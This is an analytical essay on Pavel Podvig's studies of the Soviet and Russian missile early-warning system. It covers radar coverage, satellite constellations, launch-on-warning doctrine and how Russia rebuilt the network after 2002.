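# Pavel Podvig's History of the Soviet and Russian Missile Early-Warning System

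## What missile early warning does and what Podvig's 2002 study argued

A missile early-warning system is a network of satellites, radars and command centres that detects a ballistic missile attack before the warheads land. The United States and the Soviet Union both built one during the Cold War, and Russia took over what it could of the Soviet system after 1991. Such a system is meant to give a country's leaders a few minutes to learn that an attack is under way, how large it is and where it came from, while they still have the forces and communications to respond. It can fail by missing an attack or by reporting one that is not happening. Since the end of the Cold War, people have worried mostly about false reports from Russia's system, and about whether a decaying network makes a mistaken nuclear launch more likely.

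Pavel Podvig, a physicist who trained in Moscow, has followed the system through open sources since the early 1990s. He began with the satellites, using orbital data in *The Operational Status of the Russian Space-Based Early Warning System* (1994) to work out which still functioned. In 2001 MIT Press published *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a reference book that he edited. His main study of the warning system is *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (2002), an article in the journal *Science and Global Security*. Podvig concluded that the system had in many respects decayed further than it appeared, but that the decay was less dangerous than people feared. Two years earlier, in *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000), he and the missile specialists Geoffrey Forden and Theodore Postol had warned that the same decay was raising the risk of accidental nuclear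 war.

### From launch to impact

A land-based intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia. Its engines burn for only the first few minutes and stop when the missile is 200 to 300 km up. The warheads then coast through space in a long arc to their targets. A submarine can fire from much closer. In *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch* (2006), Podvig put the flight time of an American submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) to Moscow at about 15 minutes or less.

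Satellites cover the start of the flight, when the engines are burning and the exhaust gives off intense infrared radiation that stops when the engines do. Podvig calculated in 1994 that a plume emits enough energy for a fairly insensitive detector, but the system must also distinguish the plume from sunlight reflected by clouds and the ground. Forden and colleagues thought the Soviet designers had dealt with this partly by choosing a narrow band of wavelengths near either 2.7 or 4.3 micrometres. Carbon dioxide in the exhaust radiates strongly in both bands, and water vapour does so in the shorter one. The same gases in the cold atmosphere absorb sunlight in those bands, so the plume stands out against a relatively dark Earth. But the atmosphere also hides the plume at first. A satellite that views the launch site at a shallow angle, as the early Soviet ones did, detects the plume only at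 10 to 15 km altitude in the shorter band, or 30 to 40 km in the longer one. It therefore misses roughly the first minute of flight, but produces fewer false alarms.

Ground radars cover the later part of the flight. A radar sends out radio pulses and picks up their reflections from the missile or warhead, whether or not an engine is burning. A series of reflections gives a much better trajectory than a satellite can, and with many trajectories, operators can estimate the scale of the attack. The curvature of the Earth limits how far a radar can detect a warhead. An object 1,000 km up rises above the radar's horizon only when it comes within about 3,400 km. A warhead that covers 10,000 km in 30 minutes crosses those last 3,400 km in about ten, which matches the radar warning time that Podvig gave in 1994 for an ICBM attack. The United States gained more warning time, up to 20 minutes, by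 putting radars in Greenland, Britain and Alaska, but the Soviet Union had no radars outside its borders.

Having both types of sensor matters because a fault in one is unlikely to appear in the other at the same time. On 9 November 1979, someone at the American command centre in Cheyenne Mountain mistakenly loaded a training tape simulating a massive Soviet strike into a live computer. Missile crews received the warning and began preparing to launch. American leaders discovered the mistake when they looked at the raw satellite data, which showed no launches. Podvig wrote in 2006 that if the tape had corrupted both the radar and satellite channels, he thought it quite possible that the Strategic Air Command would have decided to retaliate.

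This double check is much less useful to Russia than to the United States. In most of the attack scenarios Podvig compared in 2006, the United States would confirm an attack with both types of sensor 20 to 25 minutes before the first impact. Russia might not detect the attack at all until about 20 minutes before impact, and might not get a second confirmation until 15 to 17 minutes before, or in some cases only 10. The difference comes from the locations of the two countries, their radars and the other side's submarines, so better equipment changes it only a little. Podvig was still making this point two decades after the 2002 article, when Shipler (2022), a journalist writing about the risk of mistaken launch, quoted him as saying that the radar warning "comes too late to provide a useful check".

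Responding to a detected attack also takes time. Postol (2024) allows one to three minutes for military and civilian leaders to confer, two to four for encoding, sending and authenticating a launch order, one to three for the missile crews' procedures, and one for the missile to get a safe distance from its silo, for a total of 5 to 11 minutes after radar detection. If confirmation comes ten minutes before impact, there is not enough time at the slow end of this range. At the fast end, the steps other than the conference take four minutes, which leaves the leaders about six minutes to confer and decide.

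### Three possible responses

A country that detects an attack can respond in one of three ways:

- Launch on warning (in Russian, *vstrechnyy udar*) means launching missiles on sensor data alone, before any enemy warhead has exploded.
- Launch under attack (*otvetno-vstrechnyy udar*) means launching after the first warheads have exploded but while the attack is still under way.
- Retaliation after ride-out (*otvetnyy udar*) means absorbing the whole attack and answering with the missiles that survive.

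Early warning plays a different part in each. With launch on warning, the decision depends entirely on the sensors, because nothing has yet happened on the ground to check them against. With launch under attack, the warning gives time to prepare, but the explosions show whether the attack is real. This requires missiles and command links that keep working among nuclear blasts. Ride-out can in principle do without early warning, provided that enough launchers and enough of the command system survive.

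Authors do not always distinguish between the terms. In 1994 Podvig wrote of launching missiles "out from under attack" when he meant launch on warning. He also held then that launch on warning had long been a significant part of Soviet strategy, and said in a note that ride-out had not been technically feasible. In *Russian Early-Warning System and Danger of Inadvertent Launch* (2003), a short restatement of the 2002 article, he wrote that the Soviet Union had never considered launch on warning its primary option. So the 2002 article also revised his earlier view.

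### The evidence

Podvig pieced the 2002 history together from several kinds of open sources. The most important memoir is by Yuri Votintsev, the general who had commanded the Soviet missile-defence and space-defence troops. Votintsev published it in a Russian military history journal in 1993, and Podvig cites it in a dozen of his 82 notes. An insider can supply details that no outside observer could find out, such as which design bureau got the work and what went wrong with the hardware and software, but he can also be misleading about what was working. Votintsev dated the start of limited satellite operations to 1978, but Podvig points out that there were never more than two working satellites in orbit that year, too few for a usable system. He guesses that 1978 was instead when the ground control centre began operating.

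Declassified American intelligence estimates help mainly with dates. The radar site at Mukachevo in Ukraine is missing from a map in the 1972 estimate but appears on one in the 1976 estimate, which fits Podvig's account of it as a late addition to the plan. Satellite images released by the US National Imagery and Mapping Agency gave him the coordinates of most of the radars and the direction their antennas face. He could draw coverage maps from these, but the images do not show how well the radars work, or whether they work at all. For the early-warning satellites, he relied on orbital data from the American tracking network. A working satellite makes regular small manoeuvres to hold its orbit and drifts once it stops working, so the data give a fairly reliable date for when it failed. They reveal much less about the sensors on board, and Podvig concedes that it is hard to tell even which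 generation a satellite in geosynchronous orbit belongs to.

This is good evidence of what the Soviet Union built, when, and how long it worked, but much weaker evidence of what Soviet commanders would have done with a warning. On that question, Podvig mostly infers intentions from designs, priorities and omissions, and he usually marks the inference with "seems" or "apparently".

### The argument

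Podvig's argument starts from the system's late arrival. The Soviet Union began building its first warning radars in 1963–1964 and accepted them for service in August 1970. Their designers had adapted them from satellite-tracking radars, and based on their locations and coverage, Podvig thinks they were mainly meant to supply data to the missile defences around Moscow. He added in 2003 that the Soviet Union had no missile forces that could launch on warning until well into the 1970s.

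The idea of an integrated system appeared only in about 1972, as part of an effort to organise Soviet programmes in missile defence, anti-satellite weapons, space surveillance and early warning. The draft design of that year had two layers. Satellites and over-the-horizon radars, which bounce signals off the ionosphere to reach beyond the horizon, would detect missiles just after launch. A ring of ordinary radars around the Soviet Union would then detect the approaching missiles and warheads, and would also track objects in orbit. The over-the-horizon radars never worked well enough to contribute much. The rest of the system was built largely as planned, but late. The radar network came into service in two stages, in 1976 and 1979, and the satellites followed in 1982.

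The stated goal of this programme was comprehensive coverage, but as Podvig reconstructs it, the practical requirement was to detect an attack large enough to threaten the Soviet ability to retaliate. By the early 1990s each side had about 10,000 strategic weapons, and Podvig had argued in 1994 that a disarming strike would take everything the United States had, including its land-based missiles. The satellites watched the fields where those missiles stood, and at least some of the radars would have detected them as they approached. A single missile or a small salvo might go undetected, but the system did not need to detect it because the Soviet Union would still have plenty to retaliate with. Soviet planners also expected a crisis to come before any nuclear attack, a "period of tensions" lasting hours or days in which they could disperse their forces and raise their readiness, so they had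 less need of a system that could detect a surprise strike.

Podvig says that technical difficulties were the main reason for the incomplete coverage, and that the Soviet attitude to early warning was only part of it. The best evidence for that attitude is in Soviet priorities. For example, satellites over the Pacific needed a new control station in the Far East, and the Soviet Union was in no hurry to build one. But in 1979 the Soviet leadership ordered a second generation of satellites to detect launches from the oceans, which suggests that it did not regard the gap as harmless. Podvig had also argued in his 1994 study that once the United States had submarine missiles accurate enough to destroy silos, the old satellites' ability to support launch on warning became questionable. The argument that the Soviet Union needed to detect only a massive attack works best for the 1970s, when submarine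 missiles could not destroy silos.

Podvig's statements about launch on warning show a similar tension. In 2002 he described the 1972 concept as meant to give Soviet forces that option. In 2003 he wrote that the system "was never intended to provide genuine launch-on-warning capability". The two statements are consistent only if the practical decisions count for more than the declared purpose. That is a judgement about Soviet institutions, and the documents he had do not settle it.

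In the 1990s Russia lost radars and failed to replace satellites, and in May 2001 a fire at the control station cut off all four satellites that were still working. Podvig addresses this decline in the last step of his argument. He argues that Russia had never had complete warning, so its command procedures could not have depended on it. The military also watched the decline over several years and "must have downgraded" the system's role in any decision to launch. This last claim is an inference, and he cites no order or changed procedure to support it.

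Forden and colleagues had drawn the opposite conclusion from much the same facts because they had a different view of what early warning is for. They thought the most valuable thing the American satellites had ever done was to reassure leaders that no missiles were in the air, and that Russia could not get this reassurance without working satellites. In 2002 Podvig treated the system mainly as a possible trigger, one that is safer if nobody trusts it. He addressed the reassurance argument in 2006, writing that missing information does no harm if the people deciding never planned to rely on it. He added that a sudden upgrade could be worse than the decay, because it would raise confidence in the system faster than it improved the system. This seems right in peacetime but is less convincing in a crisis, when leaders may want the information whatever the procedures assume. Podvig's only answer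 there is that the benefits would be marginal.

### Two forecasts

One of the article's two closing predictions is that the chance of the system's poor performance leading to an irreversible decision, such as a missile launch, is "virtually nil". Podvig was more cautious by 2006, when he called a launch on a false or misread warning extremely unlikely but "not zero even during peacetime", and too dangerous to tolerate. The later claim is broader, since it covers American errors as well as Russian ones and does not depend on the system being in poor condition. Neither claim is easy to test, because we would expect decades without a mistaken launch whether the chance were nil or merely small.

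The other prediction is that Russia would probably not be able to rebuild the system. A full radar network would take a "massive effort" that the country probably could not afford, and Podvig thought that cuts in nuclear arsenals might lead it to cancel most of the work. The 2003 version said more bluntly that it was "safe to assume" that Russia would never have a radar network able to warn it of an incoming attack. By 2026, however, the *Early warning* page of Podvig's site listed eleven radars of a new type in operation, along with four new satellites that may be working.

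## The ground radars: coverage, losses and rebuilding

### How a fixed radar covers a sector

An early-warning radar is a large building with a flat antenna on one or more sides. The antenna cannot turn, so the radar steers its beam electronically, using a phased array of many small elements that send out the same signal. If each element transmits slightly later than its neighbour, the waves add up in a direction to one side of straight ahead, and changing the delay moves the beam. The oldest Soviet warning radars changed the delay by changing the radio frequency, which moved the beam left and right but not up and down. Podvig says these antennas measured 200 by 20 m and operated at wavelengths of 1.5 to 2 m.

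A radar beam weakens as it turns away from the direction its antenna faces, so each antenna covers a limited sector, and a station needs several to cover a wide arc. At Skrunda in Latvia, the Soviet Union built two radars with two antennas each, pointing at 248, 293, 323 and 8 degrees (clockwise from north). The printed version of Podvig's 2002 article lists 30 degrees of coverage for every antenna. The version on his website lists 30 degrees per antenna for the older radar type, Dnestr-M, and 60 for the newer Dnepr. The website's figures are probably right, because they make the four sectors at Skrunda meet edge to edge and cover the 180 degrees from south-west to north-east.

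The lowest elevation a radar covers also affects how early it can detect a warhead. Podvig's table on his site, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2013), is based on a photograph of an official chart. It lists coverage from 5.5 to 34.5 degrees for the Dnepr and from 2 to 55 degrees for the later Daryal. By simple geometry, a radar that starts at 5.5 degrees can detect a warhead 1,000 km up from about 2,800 km away, and one that starts at 2 degrees can detect it from about 3,100 km. Against an ICBM, the difference gives about a minute more warning. The table lists maximum ranges of 4,600 km for the Dnepr and 7,200 km for the Daryal, but Podvig thinks these apply to satellites and that the ranges against warheads are shorter.

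### The Soviet network

The first two radars, Dnestr-Ms at Olenegorsk on the Kola Peninsula and at Skrunda, entered service in August 1970. They could detect missiles coming from the United States or from submarines in the Norwegian and North Seas. General Votintsev, whose memoir Podvig relies on, wrote that this system was not fully operational until 1976.

In 1967–1968 the Soviet Union began adding Dnepr radars at Skrunda, Balkhash in Kazakhstan, Mishelevka near Irkutsk, and Sevastopol in Crimea. It later added one at Mukachevo in western Ukraine. The new radars extended coverage to the North Atlantic, the eastern Mediterranean and parts of the Pacific and Indian Oceans. Olenegorsk, Skrunda, Balkhash and Mishelevka went on duty in October 1976, and Sevastopol and Mukachevo in January 1979.

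The Daryal was much more powerful, with a 30 by 40 m transmitter and an 80 by 80 m receiver in separate buildings up to 1.5 km apart. One Daryal covers about 110 degrees. The government ordered the first two in 1975, for Pechora in northern Russia and Gabala in Azerbaijan. They began working in 1984 and 1985, five years late. Podvig cites Votintsev on serious problems with the data-processing hardware and software. A plan approved in September 1979 called for five more Daryals, at Balkhash, Mishelevka, Yeniseysk, Skrunda and Mukachevo, but the Soviet Union never finished any of them.

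The same plan included a series of Volga radars to cover the sectors between the Daryals. Builders started the first in 1982 near Baranovichi in Belarus, where it would detect intermediate-range missiles launched from Europe. Work almost stopped in the early 1990s, and the radar was still being tested when Podvig's article appeared. The only radar the Soviet Union added in the late 1980s was the Don-2N at Pushkino, outside Moscow. Its four antennas each cover 90 degrees and together cover every direction, but it mainly guides the interceptors of the Moscow missile defence.

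The over-the-horizon radars contributed little because of what Podvig called "technical difficulties" in his 2003 article for the American Physical Society. That left the satellites as the only means of detecting a missile just after launch.

### Krasnoyarsk, Skrunda and the unfinished Daryals

The Daryal near Yeniseysk, usually known in the West as the Krasnoyarsk radar, was meant to cover the north-east. It broke the 1972 ABM Treaty, which limited American and Soviet missile defences and required new large phased-array radars to be on the edge of the national territory and face outward. CIA analysts (1984) found that the Yeniseysk radar was about 760 km from the nearest border and faced north-east across eastern Siberia.

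The Soviet Union hoped to avoid the problem by classifying the radar as a space-surveillance radar, which the treaty allowed inland. Podvig does not accept this classification, because the radar was the same type as the warning radars at Pechora and Gabala. American officials disagreed about its purpose. According to The New York Times' *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'* (1986), the Defense Department stressed that it might be an early step towards a nationwide missile defence, while CIA officials said it could provide early warning. Podvig favours the early-warning explanation, since the radar would have filled the one large gap in the 1979 plan. In 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation and promised to demolish the radar.

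Russia lost Skrunda because Latvia became independent. Latvia had the unfinished Daryal radar there demolished in May 1995. A 1994 agreement allowed the old radar to run until 31 August 1998. When it stopped, Russia lost its best coverage of the North Atlantic. The Don-2N covers some of the same area, but from several hundred kilometres further inland.

Podvig estimated that the Don-2N would detect a missile from the North Atlantic two to four minutes later than Skrunda would have. That delay is 9 to 24 per cent of the 17 to 22 minutes a submarine missile takes to reach Moscow, and a larger share of the warning time, because no radar detects the missile until well into its flight. Forden and colleagues calculated that in an attack from the Atlantic, Moscow could be destroyed less than ten minutes after the first radar detection. In Postol's timetable for a launch decision, leaders have one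 to three minutes to confer, so the delay could use up all of that time. The Don-2N would also be needed for missile defence during an attack. Baranovichi could help only partly, since it was not designed to replace Skrunda.

Older radars covered the same directions as the other unfinished Daryals, so leaving those unfinished opened no new gaps in coverage. But it made Russia depend on Dneprs, most of them in other countries, that were about 25 years old by 2002.

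### Was the north-eastern gap tolerable?

Podvig argued in 2002 that the gap left by the Krasnoyarsk radar was not a serious problem. The only American missiles that could use it were Trident C-4s on submarines in the Pacific, and these were not accurate enough to destroy missile silos, so the United States was very unlikely to choose them for a disarming strike. (His last sentence on this gap has "northwest", but this is evidently a slip, as he turns to the north-west in the next paragraph and calls the problem there "much more serious".)

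This argument was going out of date as he published it, because the US Navy was replacing the C-4 with the Trident D-5, which is accurate enough to attack silos, as Podvig and his co-authors had stressed in 2000. Cole (2002) reported in *Submarines* that USS Alaska, which had originally carried C-4s, test-fired a D-5 on 17 March 2002, and that three more submarines would do the same after their conversions. The journal had accepted Podvig's article less than six weeks before that test. The Navy retired the C-4 in 2005, according to Seaforces Online's *UGM-133 Trident II SLBM missile*.

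In that earlier article they had also warned that an attack from the Pacific could destroy Moscow "with zero warning time". That claim holds only if we leave out the Don-2N radar, which stands just outside Moscow and covers every direction. The C-4's poor accuracy does not refute the claim, because a missile can destroy a city without being accurate enough to hit a silo.

In 2006 the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that the United States was close to being able to destroy Russia's whole nuclear force in a first strike, partly because of the gap in Russia's radar coverage. Podvig replied that March, on Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2006), that only missiles on carefully chosen trajectories to a few targets could avoid detection, and that missiles from the Pacific could not cover all the targets of a first strike. Lieber and Press conceded that the gap might be smaller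 than they had thought, given his new data on the Mishelevka radar. But they were not convinced that it was narrow, because its size depends on how high the warheads are when they cross the radar beams. They also suggested that submarine-launched missiles could hit the targets east of Moscow while stealth bombers and cruise missiles hit those in the west.

In August, again on Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2006), Podvig reported that he had simulated launches from the same places and that the radars at Pechora or Mishelevka detected virtually all of them. The one exception he found was a possible narrow corridor from the Arctic coast of Chukotka to the missile base at Irkutsk. He noticed that Lieber and Press had put the Pechora radar too far north on their map and given it a sector of under 90 degrees instead of 110. Even if the gap were as wide as Lieber and Press thought, the Don-2N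 would detect a missile flying from the Pacific to the Dombarovskiy base in the southern Urals about 12 minutes before impact, which he called "as good as it ever going to get for Russia".

The radar sectors in Podvig's 2013 table mostly support him. The eastern edge of Pechora's sector and the northern edge of Mishelevka's intersect over eastern Yakutia, so the uncovered area is a closed wedge, not an open corridor. But the intersection is about 3,300 km from Pechora, and a warhead there is below Pechora's beam unless it is more than about 1,100 km up. So Lieber and Press were right that altitude matters. By 2013 Podvig called the gap "pretty much a myth", though he allowed that the radars might not detect some trajectories very well. His 2002 conclusion was probably right, but his reason for it was weak.

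### The rebuilding

Podvig wrote in 2002 that to restore full coverage, Russia would have to finish the Daryals, replace the old Dneprs in Ukraine, fill the gaps left by Skrunda and Krasnoyarsk, and eventually replace the radars in Azerbaijan and Kazakhstan. He thought Russia probably could not afford this. Russia has since done nearly all of it, but it built a new type of radar, the Voronezh, instead of finishing the Daryals.

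The Voronezh radar comes in several versions. The M and the more powerful VP work at metre wavelengths, the DM at decimetre wavelengths, and the SM at about 21 to 25 cm. The first Voronezh, an M at Lekhtusi, near St Petersburg, entered service in December 2006 but, according to posts in Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Blog archive*, did not begin combat duty until February 2012. Podvig noticed the rebuilding early, writing in Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Russia and the Prompt Global Strike Plan* (2006) that Russia had begun upgrading its radars and planned at least one more in the south.

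Russia could then stop relying on the sites in neighbouring countries. The table compares the sectors of the old radars with those of the new ones that took over most of their coverage. The sectors for Latvia and Ukraine are based on an assumed 60 degrees of coverage for each Dnepr antenna.

| Old site and sector (degrees) | Russia stopped using it | Main replacement and sector (degrees) |
|---|---|---|
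| Skrunda, Latvia: 218 to 38 | August 1998 | Lekhtusi: 245 to 355 |
| Sevastopol and Mukachevo, Ukraine: 142 to 290 | 2007–2008 | Armavir, first radar: 165 to 295 |
| Gabala, Azerbaijan: 115 to 205 | December 2012 | Armavir, second radar: 55 to 185 |
| Balkhash, Kazakhstan: 91 to 151 | August 2020 | Barnaul: faces south |

Russia built other Voronezh radars at Kaliningrad, Orsk and Mishelevka, where it had demolished the unfinished Daryal in 2011. Another stands near Yeniseysk, about 60 km from the site of the old Krasnoyarsk radar. The location was no longer a legal problem because the ABM Treaty had lapsed when the United States withdrew in 2002, and Podvig noted that New START did not restrict radars.

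The speed of construction helps explain why the forecast was wrong. The Daryal at Pechora took about nine years to build, from 1975 to 1984. Russia began building the radars at Barnaul, Yeniseysk and Orsk in 2013–2014 and had all three in initial operation by December 2016, as Podvig recorded on Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2017). StrategyPage's *Electronic Weapons* (2012) puts the cost at $85 million to $128 million for each radar in western Russia, but gives no source. Podvig also made his forecast after a decade in which the military was chronically short of money, and he seems to have expected the shortage to continue. He changed his mind as the radars appeared, and on Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2016) he called the upgrade "a very successful program".

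When the three radars began initial operation, the defence minister announced, somewhat prematurely, that Russia had closed all the gaps in its coverage. The radars went on combat duty in December 2017. Sputnik's *Russia Restores Radar Field Securing All-Round Defense Against Missile Attacks* cited a military source who said that the part of the network covering the area beyond the Arctic Circle was not yet working. Russian Aviation's *Russia to complete its missile warning radar network by 2019* (2017) reported that the commander of the Space Forces said in October 2017 that Russia was still building radars in the Komi Republic and the Murmansk region and would complete the network in 2019.

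By 2019 the schedule had slipped to 2021 for Vorkuta in Komi, 2022 for Olenegorsk in the Murmansk region and 2024 for a new radar at Sevastopol, according to an official whom Podvig cited on his site, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2019). American ICBMs would come from the north, where Russia still depended on the Soviet radars at Pechora and Olenegorsk for years after the announcement. The *Early warning* page of Podvig's site now lists two Voronezh radars at Vorkuta as working, the one at Olenegorsk as under construction and the one at Sevastopol as "planned (?)".

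### The network in 2026

Podvig published his latest survey of the radars in a post on Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2026) on 19 August 2026, and as of early December he had posted nothing newer about them. He is unsure about the state of the radars at Olenegorsk. The most recent Google Earth image, from 2021, shows a largely complete Voronezh there, and he does not know whether the old Dnepr still works.

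Ukrainian drones attacked Armavir on 23 May 2024 and appear to have damaged both radars there. Podvig does not know whether either has resumed operation. If neither has, Russia has lost the radars that replaced its sites in Ukraine and Azerbaijan. The radars at Kaliningrad and Baranovichi still cover much of western Europe, but they point too far west to cover the eastern Mediterranean. The damage would matter most for detecting missiles launched from submarines to the south, and much less for detecting an ICBM attack over the Arctic.

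The radar at Orsk was reportedly attacked three days later, but it is not clear whether it was damaged. Podvig's *Early warning* page still lists all three radars among the eleven Voronezhs in operation, but the number is eight if none of the three is working.

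## The satellites: how they detect launches and how their condition is judged

Radar buildings are visible on Google Earth, but early-warning satellites spend much of their time tens of thousands of kilometres away, and outsiders know little about them except their orbits. For Oko, the first Soviet system, the orbits were enough to work out what the satellites could detect and roughly when they failed. It is less clear that orbits are enough for Tundra, Russia's current system.

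### Viewing a missile against space

Oko had no look-down capability, so it could not pick out a missile's exhaust against the Earth's surface and clouds. The satellite had to look past the edge of the Earth, with the missile in front of dark space. This works only if the satellite is low in the sky as viewed from the missile. If it is too high, the line from the satellite through the missile continues into the clouds or the ground. In 1994 Podvig gave the limiting angle α as:

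cos α = (R + 10) / (R + h)

Here R is the radius of the Earth (6,378 km), 10 km is the height of the highest clouds, and h is the height of the missile in kilometres. The limit is 12 degrees for a missile at 150 km and about 14 degrees for one at 200 km. In 2002 Podvig used a limit of about 12 degrees, which leaves some time to detect the missile before its engines stop at 200 to 300 km.

From this angle, all the launch sites in a strip about 3,000 km wide appear within 0.1 degree of the Earth's edge. A single row of detectors could therefore cover them all without scanning, but the satellite had to point its telescope to within 0.1 degree. The satellite also could not detect tactical missiles, because their engines stop at too low an altitude. The main telescope had a mirror about 50 cm across, and smaller telescopes gave the operators a wide view in infrared and visible light. The satellite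 sent its images live to Serpukhov-15, a control station about 70 km south-west of Moscow.

Each satellite made two revolutions a day in a highly elliptical orbit, and on one of them it could detect launches from the American missile fields for about six hours. Four satellites could therefore just cover the day, with only one in position at a time. The Soviet design had nine, in orbital planes about 40 degrees apart. Nine six-hour periods total 54 hours, so on average a little over two satellites would be in position at any moment.

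Podvig thinks the main reason for the overlap was that sunlight, direct or reflected off clouds, could blind one satellite but was less likely to blind several at once. In 1994 he calculated that light from the setting sun could cut a satellite's useful time to 160–180 minutes, though only for the one or two satellites at the top of their orbits at sunset. Nine satellites at 160-minute intervals fill exactly 24 hours, so the full constellation would have had no gaps even if every satellite had been limited to 160 minutes.

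### Why the Soviet Union chose this design

Western analysts usually attributed the design to the lack of Soviet sensors good enough to look down. Podvig accepted that this mattered but pointed out that it does not explain the orbits, because a satellite in geosynchronous orbit can also view the missile fields at a shallow angle and stays in position all day. From 1984 the Soviet Union put Oko satellites in such an orbit, at 24 degrees west.

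In 2002 Podvig gave three other reasons. The designers had left SLBMs out because they did not consider them a serious threat to Soviet strategic forces on their own, so the system did not need to cover the oceans. A geostationary satellite watching the United States would be out of range of any control station on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union had no relay stations abroad. The early satellites also lasted only about two years, and launching one into geosynchronous orbit cost much more.

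The argument about control stations applies only to a satellite stationed far enough west to look down on the United States. Later launches showed that a satellite at 24 degrees west was within range of Serpukhov-15. The satellites' short lifetimes better explain the elliptical orbits, as does the Soviet Union's earlier experience with such orbits. According to the 1994 study, it had flown communications satellites in similar elliptical orbits since 1965 but did not launch its first geostationary satellite until March 1974, when work on Oko was already under way.

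### How station-keeping reveals a failure

To keep its six hours of coverage, an Oko satellite had to follow the same track over the ground every day. If the Earth were a perfect sphere, the satellite would need a period of 718 minutes, which is half the time the Earth takes to turn once relative to the stars. But the Earth's equatorial bulge slowly turns the plane of the orbit, which moves the ground track west by about 0.13 degrees a day.

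Controllers compensated by starting each satellite with a period of 717.5 minutes. The satellite then finished each revolution half a minute early, when the Earth still had about 0.125 degrees to turn. With two revolutions a day, this moved the track 0.25 degrees east daily, for a net movement of 0.12 degrees east.

Other disturbances then lengthened the period by about 0.008 minutes a day, which slowed the eastward movement. After about 31 days the period reached 717.75 minutes, and the two movements cancelled out. The track then moved back west and reached its starting point about 31 days later, with the period near 718 minutes. The satellite then fired its engines to shorten the period to 717.5 minutes, and the cycle began again.

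With these rounded figures, the cycle lasts about 63 days and the track moves by about 2 degrees. Podvig gives 70 to 90 days and 3 to 4 degrees. The results probably differ because this calculation treats the 0.008 minutes as constant, while he noted in 1994 that the real changes are complex and depend on where the orbit crosses the equator.

The 2002 article says that the period "decreases" between manoeuvres, but this must be a mistake. A period that starts at 717.5 minutes and decreases cannot reach 717.75, and the satellite would not need a manoeuvre to shorten it. The 1994 study correctly says that it increases.

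Without manoeuvres, a satellite drifts out of position within several months. Podvig plotted how many orbits Cosmos-2312, which Russia launched in May 1995, completed each day. The number falls slowly as the orbital period lengthens and jumps at each manoeuvre. The jumps stop in December 1997, and he concluded that the satellite had stopped working then.

This test has limits even for Oko. A satellite that fails just after a manoeuvre looks normal until the next one is due, up to three months later. One whose sensor fails while its engines still work may also look normal. A satellite that has drifted may still be of some use. Podvig calculated that Cosmos-2342, which was off station in January 2002, could still detect launches for about three hours a day.

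### From the first launches to the full constellation

The Soviet Union launched its first early-warning satellite, Cosmos-520, in September 1972. Of the first 13, launched by the end of 1979, only seven worked for more than 100 days. Each satellite carried a self-destruct package that went off if the satellite lost contact with the ground. These packages destroyed 11 of 31 satellites before the Soviet Union stopped fitting them in 1983.

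Reliability then improved. Excluding the 21 satellites that worked for less than a year, Podvig found that those launched before 1985 lasted 20 months on average and those launched later lasted 40. These averages overstate how long the satellites lasted overall, since the excluded ones made up more than a quarter of the 76 that reached orbit. Still, the longer lifetimes reduced the launches needed to maintain a constellation of nine satellites from more than five a year to fewer than three.

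Until 1981 the satellites' ground tracks were about 30 degrees too far west to detect launches from the operational American missile fields. Podvig thinks they were probably observing test launches from Vandenberg in California. In February and March 1981, four satellites manoeuvred to move their tracks east. After more satellite launches, seven were working in 1982, which was enough for continuous coverage, and the military formally accepted the system for service. It still had software problems, one of which contributed to the false alarm of 1983.

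The number of working satellites in elliptical orbits reached nine in June 1987. A geosynchronous satellite completed the constellation that December. This satellite was a valuable backup because it could detect launches at any hour, even if all the others failed.

### Decline, fire and the second generation

Russia kept eight or nine satellites working in elliptical orbits until 1996, but by March 1998 it had only three, plus one in geosynchronous orbit. The geosynchronous satellite failed in March 1999. That left almost five hours a day when no satellite could detect an American launch, and only one satellite was in position for the rest of the day. A new satellite launched in December 1999 brought the number back to four and closed the gap, but the satellites' coverage did not overlap.

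On 10 May 2001 a fire at Serpukhov-15 destroyed a building and cables, and the station lost contact with all four satellites. A few days later the Military Space Forces announced that they had restored control through other stations. Podvig checked this claim against the satellites' orbits, which showed that all four had stopped manoeuvring. He also doubted it because the early-warning satellites were incompatible with Russia's other space systems.

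Serpukhov-15 resumed work on 20 August. Cosmos-2368 began returning to its working orbit in September, but the other three had drifted too far and were unlikely to recover. By April 2002 Russia had two working satellites in elliptical orbits and a new one in geosynchronous orbit.

US-KMO, the second-generation system, had look-down capability. Podvig thought the full system would have up to seven satellites in geosynchronous orbits and about four in elliptical ones. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in February 1991. The military accepted the first part of the system in 1996, when two satellites were covering the Atlantic. One failed that November and the other in June 1999. By 2002, Russia had not put any satellites in the three positions meant for the Pacific, although the control station they needed was reportedly finished in 1998.

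Some US-KMO satellites worked for more than four years, but one stopped after 17 months and another after two months. The space writer Bart Hendrickx says in *EKS*, a detailed survey of the successor system, that some reports described the sensors as performing below expectations.

Podvig's posts on Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces record the rest of the decline. The constellation was down to two satellites in April 2007 and again in September 2010. It lost its only geosynchronous satellite in June 2014, and in February 2015 he reported that Russia had no working early-warning satellites left. Russia launched the first new-generation satellite nine months later.

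### Tundra

The space journalist Anatoly Zak lists six Tundra satellite launches in *Russia begins reviving its early-warning satellite system*: November 2015, May 2017, September 2019, May 2020, November 2021 and November 2022. The defence ministry's goal was ten satellites. Podvig's *Early warning* page includes some geosynchronous satellites in the ten. Hendrickx thinks all ten are for elliptical orbits, because a source told the news agency TASS that Soyuz-2 rockets would launch them, and the geosynchronous satellites need a larger rocket. The geosynchronous part of the system was far behind schedule when he wrote, after the fourth Tundra launch.

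Tundra's orbits suggest that it can look down and detect missiles against the Earth. A satellite reaches its highest point twice a day, once over Greenland and once over Russia's Far East. When it is high over Greenland, it is at least 40 degrees above the horizon at the American missile fields, so it could not view a missile there against space. Russian officials said in December 2019 that the system had detected 64 ballistic missile launches, 35 of them foreign. It is less certain how well Tundra distinguishes missiles from sunlit clouds. Hendrickx found that the camera is probably an updated version of one designed in the 1980s, with a cooled television tube instead of a modern solid-state sensor.

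Igor Ozar, the head of the company that builds the satellites, said in 2020 that the system had reached its minimum configuration with four satellites. If so, Russia had been without continuous satellite coverage for at least five years, from February 2015 to May 2020. This supports Podvig's view that Russia can operate its nuclear forces without such coverage, at least in peacetime.

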